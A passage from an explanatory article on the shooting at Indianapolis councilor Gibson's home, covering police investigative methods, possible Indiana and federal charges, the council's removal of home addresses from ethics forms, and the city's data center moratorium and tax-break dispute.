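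Investigators had firmer evidence of motive in another Indiana attack. On 18 January 2026, gunfire injured Judge Steven Meyer and his wife inside their home in Lafayette. Police arrested five people linked to a motorcycle club, and prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to kill the judge that centered on a domestic violence case he was about to hear, according to ABA Journal's *Plot to kill Indiana judge thickens*. Detectives can use a judge's calendar to draw up a short list of people with something to gain, whereas the data center had hundreds of known opponents, most of whom had opposed it by ordinary means.

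Even that list may be too short, because the grievances that the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams described to the Associated Press are not limited to one party or one kind of activist. Detectives therefore can't tell from the note which political circles to search.

### The coalition's denial and the activists' posts

Protect Martindale-Brightwood, the coalition formed to fight the data center, condemned the shooting the day it happened. "Any signage or messaging at the scene is not affiliated with our organization," it wrote on Facebook, according to Gizmodo's *‘No Data Centers’ Sign Found After Shooting at Indianapolis Politician’s Home*. The coalition still opposed the data center. It said it would not let violence define its movement and urged everyone involved to stick to "respectful engagement," Mirror Indy reported.

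The coalition's denial proves little by itself, because a guilty group would deny involvement too. But no police officer, prosecutor or reporter has produced evidence against the coalition, and the attack was bad for its cause. The coalition still hoped to win over councilors before they voted on the rezoning, and the shooting gave them a reason to sympathize with Gibson. The coalition could not vouch for everyone in Indianapolis who agreed with it.

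The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, reported that left-wing groups had "targeted" Gibson in the weeks before the shooting. The posts it described came mainly from the central Indiana chapter of Indivisible, a progressive activist network. One advertised two days of phone calls, in which volunteers would call residents using a script and connect them with Gibson's office. Another, on X, said nobody supported the data center but that Gibson was "committed to delivering on behalf of the developer".

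The quoted posts asked residents to telephone a politician's office, which is ordinary lobbying, though the posts were somewhat rude. None of them threatened Gibson, gave his address or suggested that anyone go to his house.

Investigators also could not identify the shooter from the posts alone. Probably many people saw them, and who they were is unknown. Someone could also have learned Gibson's position just as easily from the local news. The posts came before the shooting, but that timing does not show a connection. To connect a post with the attack, investigators would need evidence about a particular person, such as phone location data placing them near the house or messages in which they discussed the plan.

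The Daily Wire also quoted Jason Isaac, founder of the American Energy Institute, who wanted the Justice Department to look for coordination among the activist groups. He objected to the groups' foreign donors and their pressure on officials. The article cited $7.5 million for Indivisible and $2.1 million for the Sierra Club, an environmental organization. These figures, even if accurate, don't help identify who fired at Gibson's door.

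The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a Washington trade group for the data center industry, made the argument more broadly. Its co-chairs, former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves, said opponents were using "increasingly heated and false language" and that this had consequences, Heatmap reported. Heatmap's writer objected to the word "false", because data centers can have serious environmental and financial costs, but agreed that online anger was building dangerously. News of the shooting had gone viral in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers".

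Heated language may well make violence more likely in general, but showing that it did so here would require a suspect and some knowledge of what that suspect had read. Comments posted after the shooting are even less useful to detectives, unless a commenter mentioned something that police had kept secret.

### How police trace gunfire when nobody is hurt

Detectives investigating the shooting at Gibson's home had to start from objects and recordings, because Gibson has not said that he saw anyone and no other witness has spoken publicly. In many shootings, the first lead is a person, such as an injured victim who may know the attacker or a witness who may recognize a face or a car. For example, when a man with gunshot wounds walked into an Indianapolis emergency room on 19 April 2026, police traced his injuries to a shooting on the near north side. On 12 June, less than eight weeks later,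 they announced three arrests, including the wounded man's, on weapons and attempted murder charges (McDaniel, 2026, *Shooting Victim Among 3 Arrested in Indianapolis Gunfire Investigation*).

Spent casings are often the best of these. When a gun fires, its metal parts press small marks into the soft casing that vary from gun to gun. A technician photographs the casing and enters the image in ATF's national database, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network. Software then finds casings with similar marks from other shootings, and a trained examiner compares the most likely matches under a microscope. A match suggests that the same gun fired both casings but doesn't show whose gun it was, so detectives turn to the other shooting, which may have a witness, a suspect or a recovered weapon.

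Evidence from a later incident can help solve an earlier shooting. In August 2026, prosecutors charged a man with a killing near the Indiana State Fairgrounds in January 2025. He was already in custody, and a gun case from months after the killing had helped investigators build the murder case, according to *Man Served Murder Warrant In 2025 Indy Killing* (Hedrick, 2026). If detectives have casings from Gibson's house, the decisive match could likewise come from a future traffic stop or shooting. A shooter who threw the gun into a river, or never fired it again, would be much harder to find this way.

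The grooves inside a gun's barrel leave marks on bullets too, but a bullet that has gone through a door may be too bent or broken to compare. If police recover a gun, they can also ask ATF to use its serial number to trace the shop that first sold it and the first buyer. That buyer may have sold the gun or had it stolen years ago.

Video can also help by establishing the time of a shooting and showing a car or how someone walks. On 22 June 2026, neighbors' cameras recorded shooters targeting a home in Maple Glen, on the south side, for the third time in just over a month. Residents took cover and called 911 as dozens of shots were fired, according to Hedrick (2026), in *South Side Indy Home Targeted by Gunfire*. Detectives there had recordings and several witnesses from the first minutes. The search at Gibson's house began about eight hours late, and detectives would have had to ask neighbors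 for footage without knowing exactly what to look for. They could narrow the search with license plate readers or, with a court's permission, records of phones near the house around 12:45 a.m.

DNA evidence also depends on comparison. Laboratories can test a note, a plastic bag or a casing for DNA and check any profile they find against a database of profiles the authorities already have. If the shooter isn't in the database, police can't identify the shooter from the profile until they have a suspect to test or the shooter's profile is added. Investigators would also have to rule out Gibson and anyone else who had innocently handled the bag.

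Police usually need several of these methods at once. Within 24 hours in August 2026, prosecutors charged four men with murder in separate killings, the earliest from January 2025. Investigators credited tips, surveillance footage, DNA and ballistics, according to WIBC's *Four Arrested in Separate Indy Murders After Key DNA, Ballistics* (2026). The same month, IMPD announced an arrest in a fatal shooting on the near west side ten months earlier, according to Jarett Lewis's *Arrest Made Nearly a Year After West Side Indy Shooting* (2026).

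Those were all murders, which get more detectives and laboratory time than a shooting that only damages a door. Even so, 45 of the 62 homicide investigations that IMPD had opened in 2026 were still active in early July, according to *IMPD Reports Dozens of Open Homicide Cases* (Hedrick, 2026). Some of those 45 may already have had a suspect, but the figure suggests that eight months without an announced arrest is not unusual for a shooting that injured nobody. This case probably got more attention than most such shootings because the FBI helped and the victim was a councilor.

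Of these steps, only the collection of evidence on the first day is confirmed in the Gibson case. IMPD has not said publicly that it recovered casings, searched the ballistics database, obtained video or found DNA. It may have done all of these things without announcing them, since investigators have good reason not to tell a shooter what they know.

### Possible charges under Indiana law

If police find the shooter, prosecutors could bring at least three serious charges under the Indiana Code. The table gives the version of each offense that best fits the reported facts. The "advisory" sentence is the code's suggested starting point for the judge.

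| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Prison term | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal recklessness, Level 5 felony | The person recklessly, knowingly or intentionally created a substantial risk of bodily injury by shooting into an inhabited dwelling | 1 to 6 years, advisory 3 | 5 years |
| Intimidation, Level 5 felony | The person communicated a threat with one of the aims that the law lists, and drew or used a deadly weapon while doing so | 1 to 6 years, advisory 3 | 5 years |
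| Attempted murder, Level 1 felony | The person intended to kill and took a substantial step toward doing it | 20 to 40 years, advisory 30 | None |

Criminal recklessness would be the easiest charge to prove, because prosecutors would not have to show that the shooter wanted to hurt anyone or even knew that Gibson was at home. Under Indiana law, a person acts recklessly by consciously and unjustifiably disregarding a likely harm, in a way that departs substantially from acceptable conduct. Firing about 13 rounds into the front door of a family's house at night would almost certainly qualify, but proving who fired them is difficult.

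An intimidation charge would depend more on the note. The law covers threats by action as well as words, so prosecutors could treat the gunfire and the note as one communication, but they would then have to prove its purpose. One purpose the law covers is making someone fear retaliation for a lawful act they have already done, and Gibson's speech to the commission on 1 April would count as such an act. Another is making someone act against their will, such as by dropping their support for a project. The note contained no explicit demand of Gibson, so a defense lawyer could call it a slogan, though the gunfire would make that argument much weaker.

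Indiana's Supreme Court held in *Spradlin v. State* (1991) that a jury must find a specific intent to kill to convict someone of attempted murder, and recklessness is not enough. Jurors may infer that intent from how someone used a deadly weapon, and a prosecutor could point to the number of shots and the late hour, when the family was likely to be at home.

But the hour also helps the defense, since few people stand behind their front door at 12:45 a.m., and the shooter apparently aimed at the door rather than a bedroom window. A written warning also makes more sense if the shooter expected Gibson to survive. On the public evidence, attempted murder looks hard to prove. It would be easier to prove with a text message in which the shooter talked about killing Gibson.

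Prosecutors could add a charge of criminal mischief for the damage to the house. The charge would be a misdemeanor unless the repairs cost at least $50,000. Indiana law also allows prosecutors to charge anyone who knowingly helped the shooter, such as a driver, with the same offense.

Under Indiana's ordinary time limits, prosecutors would have until April 2031 to charge the two Level 5 felonies and until April 2028 to charge a misdemeanor. Time during which a suspect lives outside Indiana or hides to avoid arrest doesn't count. In a Level 5 case that would otherwise be too old, prosecutors can still file charges within a year of when DNA analysis first provides enough evidence to charge someone. Attempted murder has no deadline.

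### When a federal charge would be possible

The FBI's involvement does not make the shooting a federal crime. The main federal laws against attacking public officials protect people such as members of Congress, federal judges and federal employees, not city councilors. Federal prosecutors would need another basis for charges.

The most likely federal charge is illegal possession of the gun or ammunition. Federal law bars several groups, including people with felony convictions, from possessing a firearm or ammunition that has crossed a state or national border, as most guns in Indiana have. A violation carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors would need to identify the shooter and show that the person had the gun or ammunition, but they would not have to prove anything about data centers or Gibson.

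The federal stalking law might also apply if the shooter came to Indianapolis from another state to injure or intimidate Gibson. It carries a sentence of up to ten years when the offender uses a dangerous weapon. Federal law also prohibits threats sent by mail or over the internet. This prohibition does not cover a note left by hand at someone's door, but it might cover an earlier threatening email from the same person. No such email has come to light. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring any of these federal charges.

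Federal law defines domestic terrorism, and the shooting might meet the definition if it was meant to influence government policy by intimidation. But the definition carries no penalty, so prosecutors would have to charge the shooter with another crime.

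## Council safety rules and the data center dispute after the shooting

The council's first precaution was extra security at its meeting on the evening of 6 April. Council spokesperson Sara Hindi told Axios that committee meetings that week would probably have it too. No councilor had asked for more protection by then. Guards at the City-County Building could not protect councilors' homes, and the council's more lasting response concerned home addresses.

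### Home addresses on the ethics disclosure form

All 25 councilors file an ethics disclosure form every year. It covers their employer, their spouse's employer, board memberships, gifts worth more than $100 and any financial interest in companies that do business with the city, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Until June 2026, it also covered where they lived.

In September 2024 the council passed an ordinance from Josh Bain, a Republican, and Jessica McCormick, a Democrat, that put these forms online. Before that, anyone who wanted to read one had to file a public records request, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Council OKs revised elected-official pay, ethics disclosure ordinances*. Bain wanted the council to be among the most transparent in the country. The change presumably also let strangers find a councilor's home address without asking the city for it.

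In May 2026 McCormick sponsored a proposal to remove home addresses from the forms and the city's website. Business addresses and phone numbers would stay public, WRTV reported. Councilors would still have to disclose any city payments of more than $5,000 to their employers.

The council's ethics committee approved the proposal 4 to 1 on 27 May. Frank Mascari, a Democrat, cast the only vote against it. In July the committee had three Democrats and three Republicans. If its membership was the same in May, at least two Republicans voted yes.

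The full council was due to consider the proposal on Monday 1 June. Later that month, Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* reported that councilors had voted "earlier this month" to remove the addresses in response to the shooting. The vote was probably on 1 June, but Axios did not give the exact date or the vote count.

### The debate over the change

McCormick argued that councilors needed a clear barrier between their public roles and their private lives. McCormick believed residents would lose nothing because they could still contact councilors in all the usual ways, and that visiting someone's house was not a good way to reach them.

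Gibson told WRTV that before the shooting he had wanted people to know everything about him, including where he lived. He now thought the public probably didn't need his address. But he said the change was "not a true safeguard because you can still Google someone's address."

Bain said he had received death threats, pipe bomb threats and threats of swatting, or making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. He told the committee that removing the addresses was a result of the political climate and was not hiding, WFYI reported. Bain had helped put the forms online. He later resigned his seat to join the state's utility commission, according to Mirror Indy.

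Mascari called the attack on Gibson "terrible" but said he was "not going to hide" in what he considered a low-level political job. He told WRTV that councilors had to be open with their constituents, and that people came to his business two or three times a week for help. Those visits don't count against the proposal, because it left business addresses public. His broader objection, that elected officials shouldn't retreat from the public, is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how many people visit.

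Public home addresses let voters check that councilors live in the districts they represent, as Indiana requires. They can also show whether a councilor lives close to a project that is up for a vote. Neither station's report mentioned these uses.

Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican, pointed out that councilors' addresses were still available on other forms. He said the change was "not necessarily going to be the saving grace" for their safety. If he was right, the change offered only modest protection but also did little harm to transparency.

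### What removing an address can prevent

The change makes a councilor's home somewhat harder to find, which could stop someone who is angry after a meeting and looks up an address on impulse. A person who wants to harass the whole council can also no longer collect the home addresses from one set of official forms.

The ethics form change would do little to stop someone more patient, because old copies of the forms may survive and a search engine or property record may give the same address. Indiana already lets certain officials have their home addresses restricted on public property websites. A proposed amendment to the Indiana General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1161* (2026) would have added public defenders to the list. This restriction would help a councilor who qualified for it more than the form change does, because property websites are an obvious place to look for an owner's address.

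The benefit also depends on the threat. Swatting a councilor at home requires the home address, but emailing a death threat does not. An attacker could also go to a councilor's workplace, which the city still lists. The best argument for treating the two addresses differently is probably that a home is more exposed in some ways, since children may be asleep there and it normally has no guards.

The change came late for Gibson because he had lived in the same house for decades and many people already knew where it was. Police have not said how the shooter found it. A neighbor or acquaintance would not have needed the form, and someone from farther away could have looked elsewhere. No evidence shows that the new rule would have prevented the attack.

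On 23 July the council's ethics committee discussed other disclosure rules, which would make councilors report their salaries and any stock they held in companies that did business with the city or lobbied it. It also considered banning councilors from signing nondisclosure agreements about city projects and creating a searchable database of the disclosure forms. The database would have made councilors' home addresses even easier to find if the forms had still included them.

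### The council approves Metrobloks

The council approved the Metrobloks rezoning on 4 May, four weeks after the shooting and before it took up the address proposal. Jesse Brown tried to pull the item from the agenda, which would have delayed the decision and required a public hearing, but his motion failed. WFYI reported that police had still not arrested anyone over the shooting.

Mirror Indy (2026) explained that only the councilor for the affected district could make that request, and Gibson had already declined to. The article said that Brown did not represent Martindale-Brightwood, although earlier reports placed part of the neighborhood in his district. The discrepancy didn't matter for Brown's motion, because the drive-in site is in Gibson's district.

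Brown said afterward that no decision would please everyone and asked why the council wouldn't "err on the side of" a separate vote and a hearing.

Neither news outlet reported that the shooting had affected the vote. The outcome can be explained without the shooting, since Gibson had already refused to call the rezoning down.

At the same meeting, the council passed a resolution by Brown urging the commission to temporarily stop approving data centers. The vote was unanimous, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026), but the resolution was only a recommendation. This was compatible with the council's other vote that night, which let the disputed Metrobloks data center go ahead, because the resolution concerned future projects and the commission had already approved Metrobloks.

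### From new rules to a pause

The city had originally planned to regulate data centers without stopping them. In April its planners published a draft ordinance that would create a special zoning district, SU-47, and require a full rezoning and a public hearing for every new data center. The draft Axios described in May limited noise to 65 decibels at the property line and required at least 200 feet between a data center's main building and protected land, such as homes, schools and churches.

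Community groups thought the draft was too weak. Its noise limit, for example, was 10 decibels higher than the figure in the Metrobloks noise study, and an increase of that size sounds roughly twice as loud. The comparison is imperfect because the draft limit applied at the data center's property line, while the study's figure applied at the edge of a residential lot. Still, the limit would have done little to reassure people living directly across the street.

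Planners postponed the commission's hearing on the draft twice, on 20 May and 3 June, to review comments and revise the text. They promised to be ready by 1 July. On 10 July Council President Maggie Lewis announced that the council would seek a moratorium (a temporary ban on new approvals), and Mayor Joe Hogsett backed it three days later, according to Indy Politics.

The council approved the moratorium 23 to 1 on 10 August. It runs until 31 December 2027, while a committee of experts and residents studies issues such as building height, noise and environmental effects. Hogsett's budget plan included $150,000 for the work. Lewis said the pause would give councilors more time to improve the proposed rules, Mirror Indy (2026) reported.

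Hart cast the only vote against the pause, so Gibson either supported it or didn't vote. Either is consistent with his view in January that only some data centers were worth having. Hart preferred clear standards, which the city could tighten by negotiating extra commitments from each developer. He also supported the DC Blox data center planned for his district, according to WFYI's *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (2026).

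The Metropolitan Development Commission gave the measure final approval on 19 August by 6 votes to 0, and people in the room cheered. Hart had asked the commissioners to send it back. He warned that the pause would last until a new council took office in 2028, and that developers would then know far more about data centers than the new councilors did. His worry is reasonable, but the committee's work could help by giving the new council written standards.

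Business groups also objected. Matt Mindrum, president of the Indy Chamber, argued that the moratorium made Indianapolis look less open to business and could drive away billions of dollars in investment.

### Why the pause does not stop Metrobloks

The moratorium exempts three projects the city had already approved: Metrobloks, DC Blox on the east side and Sabey in Decatur Township. Commissioner Brian Murphy questioned whether the text made this clear, since it banned the "permitting or allowance" of any data center and the three companies might still need permits. The council had rejected an amendment that would have settled the point, according to WFYI's *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County* (2026).

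The commission's attorney, Chris Steinmetz, answered that state law settled the question. Under Indiana's vested rights statute, the rules in force when a developer files a land use application apply to that project for three years, even if the city later adopts new ones. If the three years run from Metrobloks's filing in October 2025, the project is protected until October 2028, well after the moratorium ends.

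The pause came too late to block the project that people in Martindale-Brightwood had fought. At the 10 August meeting, Brown also tried to introduce a proposal to remove members of the commission, accusing some of them of ignoring communities. The council voted 17 to 7 against considering it.

Anderson (2026), in *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium*, wrote that Lewis's announcement followed months of protests and calls from residents for a pause. Many of those protests took place before the shooting. Other parts of Indiana were making similar decisions. A dozen counties had pauses in place by June, and at least 17 had enacted them by August. Marshall and Cass counties had banned data centers outright. The published record therefore doesn't support seeing the moratorium as a victory for the person who wrote "No Data Centers".

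### Tax breaks and the next election

The city's remaining decision on Metrobloks was whether to grant it tax breaks. In August the company was still negotiating them, and the commission moved its hearings on them to 16 September (Blanchard, 2026). The decision was still pending on 3 December, when Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026) put the request at $183 million. Focal News is a little-known outlet, so the figure may be unreliable.

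The negotiations also affect what the neighborhood gets, because Metrobloks had tied the size of its infrastructure contribution to the tax abatement. If residents who oppose the abatement succeed, the contribution may be smaller, though many of them never wanted the data center.

DC Blox's experience suggests that approving a site doesn't guarantee a company will build there. In early December, the company withdrew its request for $113 million in tax breaks, which left the future of its $2 billion campus unclear (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). Focal News reported that the council had appeared ready to reject the request.

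The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that data centers were also fueling campaigns against sitting councilors in the 2027 council election. The fight that the Black Church Coalition had warned of in April seems to have begun. The article was last modified on 4 December 2026 but may have been published earlier.

Gibson could be vulnerable in the Democratic primary. He won the last one by only 365 votes, and it effectively decided the seat. A challenger could overcome a margin that small by winning over fewer than 200 of his voters. But opposition at public meetings doesn't reliably show how a whole district will vote, and some voters may admire Gibson for refusing to back down after the shooting.
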